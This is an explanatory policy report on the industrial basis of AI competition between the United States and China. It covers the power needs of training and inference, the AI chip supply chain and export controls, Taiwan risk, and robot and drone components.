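A superintelligence race and widespread use both need a great deal of power, but in different places. Training a leading model uses a very large number of chips that constantly exchange data, so developers want them at one site or a few closely linked ones. These sites can be far from any city, since no customer is waiting for an answer. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined a single cluster of 100 GW by about 2030. At 80% load it would use 700 TWh a year, about a sixth of what the United States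 generates and more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Widespread use of AI depends mostly on inference, which already uses more electricity than training. Operators can divide inference among many medium-sized sites that fit into existing grids, and small models can run on phones and office computers. Demand rises and falls with the working day. Some uses, such as conversation and the control of machines, need a data centre nearby, so a country that wants AI in its factories and hospitals needs reliable power and good networks in many regions. Other uses can wait, and a provider can run them wherever power is cheap at that hour.

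Intelligence recursion would make this difference less clear. Automated researchers run on inference, but a laboratory that feared spies would keep them at a few guarded sites alongside its training runs. Its power demand would then resemble that of a race to superintelligence even when it wasn't training anything.

The goals also affect how flexible a data centre can be. A laboratory can pause a training run on a hot afternoon more easily than a hospital can do without its AI. In principle, training therefore suits the arrangement the Duke researchers describe, in which new users connect sooner if they agree to use less electricity at peak times. But a laboratory that thinks a few weeks could decide the race will be reluctant to accept those terms.

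Concentrating a project at one giant site also makes it more vulnerable to attack. A rival could stop the project without reaching the chips by damaging the large transformers outside, which take two to three years to replace at normal delivery times.

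## How secure is the supply of AI chips, and should they be sold to a rival?

China can generate the electricity for a much larger fleet of AI chips, but its factories can't yet make enough of them. American companies design the best chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of these using Dutch machines and Korean memory. No country can currently make a leading AI chip by itself. Since 2022 Washington has used its position in this supply chain to keep the best chips out of China. The two ideas of winning in AI conflict most directly over these sales, because seeking the largest market share for American products is a reason to sell chips to Chinese companies, while racing to superintelligence is a reason to withhold them.

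### From design to finished chip

An AI chip starts as a plan for arranging tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold worldwide but owns no chip factories. AMD, Google and Amazon design others. Engineers at all these companies rely on design software from a few suppliers, chiefly the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, the software that developers have used to program its chips since 2007. Code written for CUDA needs changes before it will run on another company's chip, so customers hesitate to switch.

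A chip factory, or fab, builds the design on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres wide. It coats the wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The whole process takes about three months. Lithography machines project the patterns, and the finest patterns need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light with about a fourteenth of the previous generation's wavelength. ASML produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. It buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss and develops its light source in California. The American parts give Washington a say in where ASML sells, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one of these machines to China.

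The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make anything comparable.

A fast processor is of little use if it spends its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking eight or more memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute over sales to China, has the same processor as the older H100 but about three-quarters more memory. The Korean company SK Hynix had about 60% of the HBM market in mid-2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest.

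In the last main step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a thin sheet of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work too, nearly all of it in Taiwan. In 2023 and 2024, a shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output more than a shortage of processors did.

| Step | Leading companies | Main location | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei and Cambricon design weaker chips |
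| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Fabs use older machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC is several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea | Local makers are just starting |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Local companies can do much of the work |

### The memory shortage

Memory became one of the scarcest parts of the AI chip supply chain in 2026. According to Micron, a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to HBM makes much less memory overall. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. In December, Micron said it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary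 memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter. New memory factories take years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly.

Large buyers have responded by paying for supplies well in advance. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rising from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. A government or start-up that needs a few thousand chips can't make commitments on that scale and may have to wait. The shortage also affects the argument about selling to China, because when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold to a Chinese customer is one that another buyer doesn't get.

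### What Huawei and SMIC can make

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors with a 7-nanometre process, a generation TSMC introduced in 2018. SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to expose the same layer several times to draw fine patterns. Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects.

Defects do most harm to large chips, and AI processors are among the largest. If defects land at random, the share of chips that escape them is about

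e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 87% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 40% of AI processors with an area of 6.5. Halving the defects would raise the second figure to 63%, giving over half as many processors again from the same machines. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier.

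Huawei's output of AI chips has been rising from a low base. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Huawei's past sales overstate what SMIC could make, because some of its earlier chips contained processors made by TSMC. By one estimate, TSMC had supplied more than two million of these processors to an intermediary.

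Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's, which a count of chips does not show. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts the 910C at 60% to 70% of the H100's speed in running language models, and at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's newer B300 in the low-precision arithmetic that models often use. By the second measure, 600,000 of Huawei's chips would equal about 86,000 B300s. For comparison, Washington agreed in November to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar alone.

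At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. It also admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Memory is another limit, because American rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024 and Chinese companies have little experience making it.

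China is also trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret state programme, which some participants compared to the Manhattan Project, had a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. There is no public sign of a similar Chinese programme for superintelligence.

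### Why Taiwan is the weak point

TSMC's most advanced fabs are in Taiwan, an earthquake-prone island that China claims as its territory. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and keeps only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas, which fuels much of its electricity. A blockade could therefore stop the fabs without damaging them. If China invaded, it would probably not gain working fabs, because they depend on a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals and technicians.

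*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan in the next decade at 10% or more. The paper argues that an invasion would hurt the West's AI industry much more than China's, because China spends the equivalent of America's 2022 CHIPS Act on its own chipmaking every year. The West's chip advantage could then become a Chinese one.

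That reversal would take time, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If American companies hold 70% of 15 million and Chinese ones 10%, China is about 9 million behind. Huawei's 600,000 chips for 2026 are worth about 400,000 H100-equivalents by the more generous of Hart's measures. If Chinese output doubled every year and the United States received no new chips, China would catch up in a little under five years. This estimate is crude because it ignores other Chinese chipmakers, American fabs and chips wearing out, but it suggests that losing Taiwan would first stop American compute from growing, and would remove the American lead only if no other source of chips appeared for years.

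A freeze in growth would still be serious for either goal. An American company would have to stop adding customers or take chips from research to serve new ones. A laboratory in the middle of an intelligence recursion would have to continue with the chips it had. A rival could therefore slow an American superintelligence project by disrupting the chip supply in the Taiwan Strait, without attacking a data centre on American soil.

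### Fabs in the United States, Japan and Europe

The United States has made the most progress in reducing its dependence on Taiwan. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, using the same 4-nanometre generation as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from the site in October 2025. A second fab, for 3-nanometre chips, is due to start production in 2027. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and expects the finished site to have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Intel began making its most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, though mostly for its own products, and Samsung has been building a fab in Texas with Tesla as its main customer.

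American chip packaging lags behind fabrication. Blackwell processors from the first Arizona fab have had to be flown to Taiwan to be joined to their memory, so a blockade of Taiwan would stop them too. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a large plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expects production to start in 2028.

Japan supports a new company, Rapidus, which made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in July 2025 and aims for large-scale production in 2027. That is an ambitious schedule for a company that has never made a commercial chip. TSMC also runs a fab on the Japanese island of Kyushu that makes older kinds of chips, and in February 2026 it said a second fab there would make 3-nanometre chips.

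Europe makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips but few of the chips themselves. Intel makes some in Ireland, but it cancelled a much larger German project in 2025. TSMC's fab in Dresden will make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry. The European Union has a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors estimated in 2025 that it would reach about 12%.

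### The price of making chips at home

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider domestic chipmaking central to economic security. They argue that nobody should depend on one of the world's most volatile regions for the most important resource in new technology. If AI agents can do much of the economy's work, they add, a nation's economic power may come to depend on how many chips it has. They compare chip factories to the Manhattan Project's uranium plants in Tennessee. They accept that domestic chips would cost more and want governments to pay the difference.

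Chips from a single factory outside Taiwan cost modestly more. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost her company 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to large-scale production, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and the US government had agreed to give it $6.6 billion in grants. If a government started now, it could expect useful output around 2031, after many supporters of a superintelligence race expect the race to be over.

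Making every stage of the chain domestic would be far more expensive. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that the United States would need $350 billion to $420 billion of extra investment to meet its own demand for all kinds of chips. They also estimated that self-sufficiency in every major region would cost at least $1 trillion and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The trade body's members would lose from a break-up of the global market, which may have influenced the study. It also predates the AI boom, so the investment needed would probably be larger now. Still, the American figure is only about the price of eight or nine 1 GW AI data centres, and companies already plan to build many more than that.

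To become fully self-sufficient in AI chips, a country would need to reproduce ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors, Japan's specialised chemicals and Korea's memory. China's long effort has gone slowly despite heavy funding, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. Hendrycks and his co-authors want something more modest, advanced chip factories on friendly soil. These would protect supply if Taiwan were lost, but not if relations broke down with the Netherlands or South Korea, which is much less likely.

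Taiwan has its own objection to moving chip production abroad. Many Taiwanese think the world's need for their chips discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to defend them, an idea they call the silicon shield. Each fab in Arizona weakens that shield a little. Taiwan's government has said it wants TSMC's overseas fabs to stay two generations behind those at home.

### The case for selling to China, and against

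At the September 2025 conference, Krishnan defended chip sales to China as a way to weaken Huawei, while Amodei warned that even older American chips would improve Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued that July that the United States should sell China enough chips that its "developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

Amodei has argued more strongly for export controls elsewhere, writing in January 2025 that well-enforced controls were the "most important determinant" of whether the world would have one leading AI power or two. A year later, after the Trump administration had allowed sales of the H200, he compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

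The market-share case combines three claims. The first is that sales in China pay for American research. This was plausible when China was a large part of Nvidia's business, but Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, with almost nothing from Chinese data centres. If it sold a million H200s to China at about $27,000 each, a price Reuters reported in December 2025, it would take in $27 billion, or about 23% of that quarter's revenue.

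The claim that Nvidia's sales to China deprive Huawei of revenue is also doubtful, because Huawei says it can't make enough chips. Until its output catches up with demand, extra Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's sales. They might still hold down Huawei's prices, and so its profits, which is a weaker form of Krishnan's argument.

The claim about developers is the most durable, because programmers who learn CUDA may keep using it for years. But according to the Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, which would remove much of Nvidia's software advantage. Washington has also allowed, forbidden and again allowed sales of the same chip, so even Chinese developers who prefer CUDA have a reason to learn the alternative.

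Amodei's side has to show that the chips would make Chinese models better and that better Chinese models would take American customers. There is some evidence for both. Chinese laboratories say that compute limits them, and Chinese models already process most of the tokens on OpenRouter. American developers wouldn't have to lose much business for the sales to be a bad deal. By a rough calculation, selling 100,000 H200s would bring in $2.7 billion, or $540 million for each year of a five-year working life. If the models trained and run on those chips took more than $540 million a year from American companies, the United States would lose revenue overall. This calculation favors Amodei's side in one respect, because a Chinese buyer who couldn't get the H200s would find some other compute and win some of those customers anyway.

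The sale thus raises the American share of chips and the Chinese share of models, and the market-share view alone doesn't settle which matters more. Lock-in suggests that chips matter more, since customers can easily replace models. Someone who believes in a superintelligence race has a clear reason to oppose the sale, because it gives the rival the compute it lacks.

### From the H20 to the H200

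The United States first banned sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the limits, then designed the H20 after Washington tightened the rules a year later. The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100, but its fast memory made it useful for inference.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in effect a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Axios pointed out that this conflicted with the aim of gaining market share, since the money came from the American companies that were supposed to expand.

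By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and then told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a tiny fraction of its revenue.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, but the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. Seven months after Trump's decision, Kessler told Congress that "very few shipments" had taken place.

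In July 2026 Beijing was considering letting Chinese companies buy 200,000 H200 chips, less than half of what they had requested (Zafar 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in AI training while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

The first shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were small. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the two firms to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, and regulators told companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and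 Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

China is known to have received far fewer H200s than its companies were permitted to buy. On the same assumptions as before, a million H200s, or 100,000 for each of ten buyers, would have raised China's stock of compute by about two-thirds from its level at the end of 2025. The 20,000 known deliveries raised it by a little over 1%. So far, the decision on the H200 has not helped Chinese laboratories much, as Amodei feared it would, or won Nvidia much business, as Krishnan hoped. In November Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres.

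### Renting the chips instead

Until late 2026, American rules did little to stop Chinese companies from using American chips without importing them. A laboratory in Beijing could rent Blackwell processors in a Malaysian data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. The law firm adds that the rule makes it harder for designers that Washington hasn't approved to have advanced chips made at foreign fabs, as Huawei did at TSMC.

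BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export controls, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The announcement also committed the United States to promoting American technology around the world. That aim conflicts with the rule in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where the data centres that served Chinese clients also bought American chips.

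Those data centres began looking for American clients within days, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule was only days old by then, but a small fall is what one would expect if other customers wanted most of the capacity that Chinese customers could no longer rent.

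### What Congress is weighing

Congress has been moving to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. By 9 December 2026 the House's final version of the next bill included three stricter measures, and Congress expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

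The AI Overwatch Act, the main one of three chip acts in the US defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Washington could still allow sales of the weaker H200 case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling by making it possible to check where a chip is, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. Foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of South Korea's memory makers, would be exempt from the new equipment controls, 부산일보 reported in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) ("Three chip acts in the US defence bill, with an exception for Samsung's and SK's existing Chinese plants").

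Support for the three measures grew after a Senate hearing in early December, at which lawmakers asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore, was involved in smuggling, which the company denies. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, opposes the measures and says he thinks the controls would harm the American chip industry. China objected in July, when lawmakers first moved to add the measures to the bill. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) calls that move a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

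A ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, since the administration doesn't allow them now. It would matter if Trump wanted to offer Blackwell chips in a trade deal with China. The equipment controls could have a larger effect over time, because SMIC depends on foreign machines to expand.

### What the controls have done to Chinese laboratories

Four years of controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from matching American models within months. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023, and many people took its efficiency as proof that the controls had failed. But the controls had gaps in those years. Chinese companies could buy weakened chips and rent compute abroad, and smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into the country in 2024, by a middle estimate from CNAS. The record therefore doesn't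 show what Chinese companies could do without these sources of compute.

There is better evidence that the chip shortage slows Chinese developers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. The failures delayed the model's release. Companies that asked for more than 400,000 H200s presumably couldn't get enough good chips at home.

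The remote-access rule is a stronger test because it affects companies that had planned around rented chips. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents compute to train its models and prefers overseas providers. According to a November Business Times report citing people familiar with the company, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. That could delay its next major model, Kimi K4, until mid-2027.

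By Raschka's way of counting, Moonshot's lag would average about 155 days if it released a flagship every six months, each began 64 days behind, as its latest did, and the lag then grew daily until the next release. With a release every 12 months, the average would be about 246 days. Smaller updates between major releases would shorten the lag, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, while training on less compute would probably lengthen it.

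These are expectations from anonymous sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to describe its effects as severe. The controls are also only one cause of delay. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, before the new rule could have had much effect. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and thought the rule might now push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* discusses the chip controls and the distillation defences together, and their effects will be hard to separate.

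The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, as Huang warned. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* ("The head of Huawei", ServerNews, 2026). Hart expects Huawei to have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of the year, and reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller rival, grew nearly twentyfold in the first half of 2026. Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect Chinese companies to supply almost the whole market.

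American policy only partly explains Nvidia's retreat from China. Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips while Washington allowed them, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes the retreat to both geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. Looser American rules might have given Nvidia a few more years of sales in China, but probably not a lasting share of a market that Beijing intends domestic firms to supply.

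## Who makes the robots and drones that AI will run?

A superintelligent AI might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but building it would still take factories, machine tools, metals and parts, which take much longer to put in place than a program takes to write. Many critics of the superintelligence race conclude that industrial capacity limits the value of a lead in software, and that a country with many robot and drone factories may gain more from a given AI than the country that invented it.

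Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarised a version of this argument by two analysts in Foreign Policy, who pointed to China's focus on robotics. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lends the argument some support. It classes the design of military drones as a "tame" problem, which engineers can solve by experiment, and securing the supply chain as a "wicked" one, which is never clearly finished. A superintelligence would help more with the design than with the supply chain.

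### How fast could AI build factories?

Supporters of the race reply that very capable AI would soon expand the factories too. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how this might happen. At first AI would direct human workers, for example by guiding a novice through a skilled machinist's job. Later, robots would make most of the parts for more robots, and the number of robots might double in about a year, then faster.

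Industry has grown that quickly before. The United States made about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, doubling its output about every 11 months. But it started with the world's largest industrial economy, many unemployed workers and car factories it could convert. China now has the stronger starting position in robots and drones.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on speed. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. The calculation assumes that China's capacity to make robots and drones is also nine times as large, and that it grows by 10% a year. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that 10% is the top of the growth range that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, expects for the Chinese robot market. If the United States built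 superintelligence first and used it to expand its factories, it would match China's output after the times below.

| American output doubles every | Time to match China |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 3.7 years |
| 3 years | 16 years |

Most recent estimates put Chinese models two to ten months behind American ones. If that gap held for superintelligence, American output would have to double every three months or faster to match China's before China had similar AI. After that, China could use the same methods on a larger base.

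If better designs made each American drone worth three Chinese ones, the times in the table would halve. The calculation also leaves out attacks that need little hardware, such as AI-run cyberattacks. A leader that could stop its rival from building superintelligence could take as long as it liked to expand. The industrial argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a short lead would win a conventional war, and weakest if the leader can do decisive damage through computers alone.

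### Where the factory robots are

An industrial robot is usually a programmable arm, fixed in place, that welds, lifts or paints. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, counted more than 600,000 installations in 2025, up 11% from 2024. China accounted for 59% of them. The table combines these figures with the IFR's latest robot densities, taken from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* ("Only four countries have more robotised industry than Sweden", 2026).

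| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

Installations in the European Union as a whole fell by 11%, according to Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

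China installs far more robots than any other country but ranks only 19th in robot density. In November 2024, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked it third, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers. China's statistics office then updated its employment data, and IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put the figure for 2024 at 166. With about 2 million robots in Chinese factories, the new figure implies some 120 million manufacturing workers, while the old one implied fewer than 40 million. The drop in density comes from the revised worker count, not from a loss of robots. Articles that still rank China above Germany and Japan are using the old count.

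South Korea's figure needs similar caution. The Robot Report gave it as 1,220 in June 2026, but five months later the IFR gave 1,066, even though Korea had installed 30,000 more robots. The most likely explanation is another data revision.

Robot density measures how automated a country's factories are, but competition over supply depends more on who makes the robots. Chinese companies supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their share fell from 57% in 2024 because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, by 27% compared with 15%. Foreign companies still compete well in the largest market, although some, such as the Swiss company ABB, build robots in China. The other traditional leaders are Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan and Kuka of Germany, which the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought a decade ago. The United States has no industrial robot maker of that size, so most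 robots in American factories come from foreign companies.

The Chinese government wants its robot makers to lead in technology as well as volume. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth.

### Inside a robot

Electric motors turn a robot's joints. Copper coils in each motor push against permanent magnets, and the strongest such magnets contain the rare-earth metal neodymium. Small amounts of two scarcer rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, stop the magnets from weakening when the motor gets hot. A humanoid robot has dozens of joints and needs about 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, somewhat more than an electric car.

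Motors of this size spin quickly but with little force, so gears trade speed for force. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute, a 100-to-1 gear turns the joint 30 times a minute with nearly 100 times the force. The gears must have almost no play, or the hand at the end of the arm will wobble. Sensors measure each joint's position and the force on it, and detect what is around the robot. A controller, which in newer machines includes an AI computer, reads the sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. If the robot moves around, a battery supplies the power.

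| Part | Main producers | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China, with Japan far behind | Very hard; new refineries and magnet plants take years |
| Motors | China, Japan, Germany | Moderate, but most need Chinese magnets |
| Precision gears | Japan, with China catching up | Hard; requires specialised grinding skills |
| Sensors | Japan for cameras, China for laser scanners, Germany and the US for force sensors | Moderate; alternatives usually cost more |
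| Batteries | China, South Korea, Japan | Easy in robot-sized quantities |
| Controllers | US-designed AI chips made in Asia; motor chips from Germany, the US and Japan | Hard for China, easier for others |

Gears are the clearest exception to Chinese dominance. The Japanese company Nabtesco makes about 60% of the gears in the heavier joints of industrial robots, and another Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, leads in the light, flat gears that suit arms and hands. Chinese rivals such as Leaderdrive sell similar gears for less and are improving.

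Batteries are less of a problem than the attention they get suggests. Fifty thousand humanoid robots with 2.3-kilowatt-hour batteries, the size Tesla chose for Optimus, would need about as much battery capacity as 2,000 electric cars. Korean companies could easily supply that.

China depends on other countries for the best AI computers. Unitree, one of China's leading humanoid makers, offers robots with Jetson computers from the American company Nvidia. Washington could restrict those computers as it has restricted data-centre chips, but a robot can work with a much weaker processor, which Chinese companies are better able to make.

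### Small drones

A small military drone is simpler than a robot and contains many of the same parts. A typical one has four motors with rare-earth magnets, a circuit board that regulates each motor's speed, a flight controller, a battery, a camera, a radio and a carbon-fibre frame. China is the largest producer of nearly all of these parts because its companies dominate the civilian drone market, where DJI alone has most of the world's sales. Ukraine has built millions of drones since 2022, many for a few hundred dollars each, and has relied heavily on Chinese parts.

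Individual drone parts are easier to replace than robot gears, since many countries can make small motors and circuit boards. Making them by the million at Chinese prices is harder. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut it off from its main battery supplier. Although Skydio was well funded and batteries are a common part, it could not bring in new suppliers until the following spring, and it limited customers to one battery per drone in the meantime.

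The US government has since tried to create a market for drones without Chinese parts. The Pentagon, which already had to avoid Chinese components, launched a $1 billion programme in late 2025 to buy several hundred thousand cheap attack drones over about two years. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made drone models and key components from the American market. These measures guarantee buyers for American factories, but they don't lower the factories' costs or supply the magnets that drone motors need.

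### What humanoid robots do at work

Humanoid robots attract attention because they could, in principle, do any job in a workplace designed for people, but they are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped more than two-thirds of them, while Tesla and the American start-up Figure shipped around 150 each. For 2026, TrendForce forecast more than 50,000 worldwide, and the bank Morgan Stanley forecast 28,000 in China alone. Even the larger figure is under a tenth of the number of industrial robots that the IFR expects factories to install in 2026.

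Many other machines that AI could run don't look like people. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) puts sales of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing lines, at almost 250,000 in 2025. About 117,000 of those moved goods.

Most of the humanoids sold so far have gone to researchers, teachers and entertainers, and the ones in factories and warehouses do narrow jobs. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 an hour. Digit, a robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. UBTech, a Chinese maker that sells to car factories, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain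 tasks such as stacking boxes.

Rare situations are a large part of the difficulty. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) compares humanoids with self-driving cars, which handle ordinary roads well but over a lifetime of driving meet many unusual conditions that their training didn't cover. At the BMW pace, a robot that placed 99.9% of parts correctly would still fail three or four times a week, and a fleet of 500 would need help about 360 times a day. Sexton adds that humanoids are lighter and slower than cars, so their mistakes do less harm and companies can deploy them earlier. AI has improved greatly since Sexton wrote, but better models don't repair worn hands or loose gears. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reported that humanoids still faced pressure to prove their efficiency in real workplaces.

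### China's controls on rare earths

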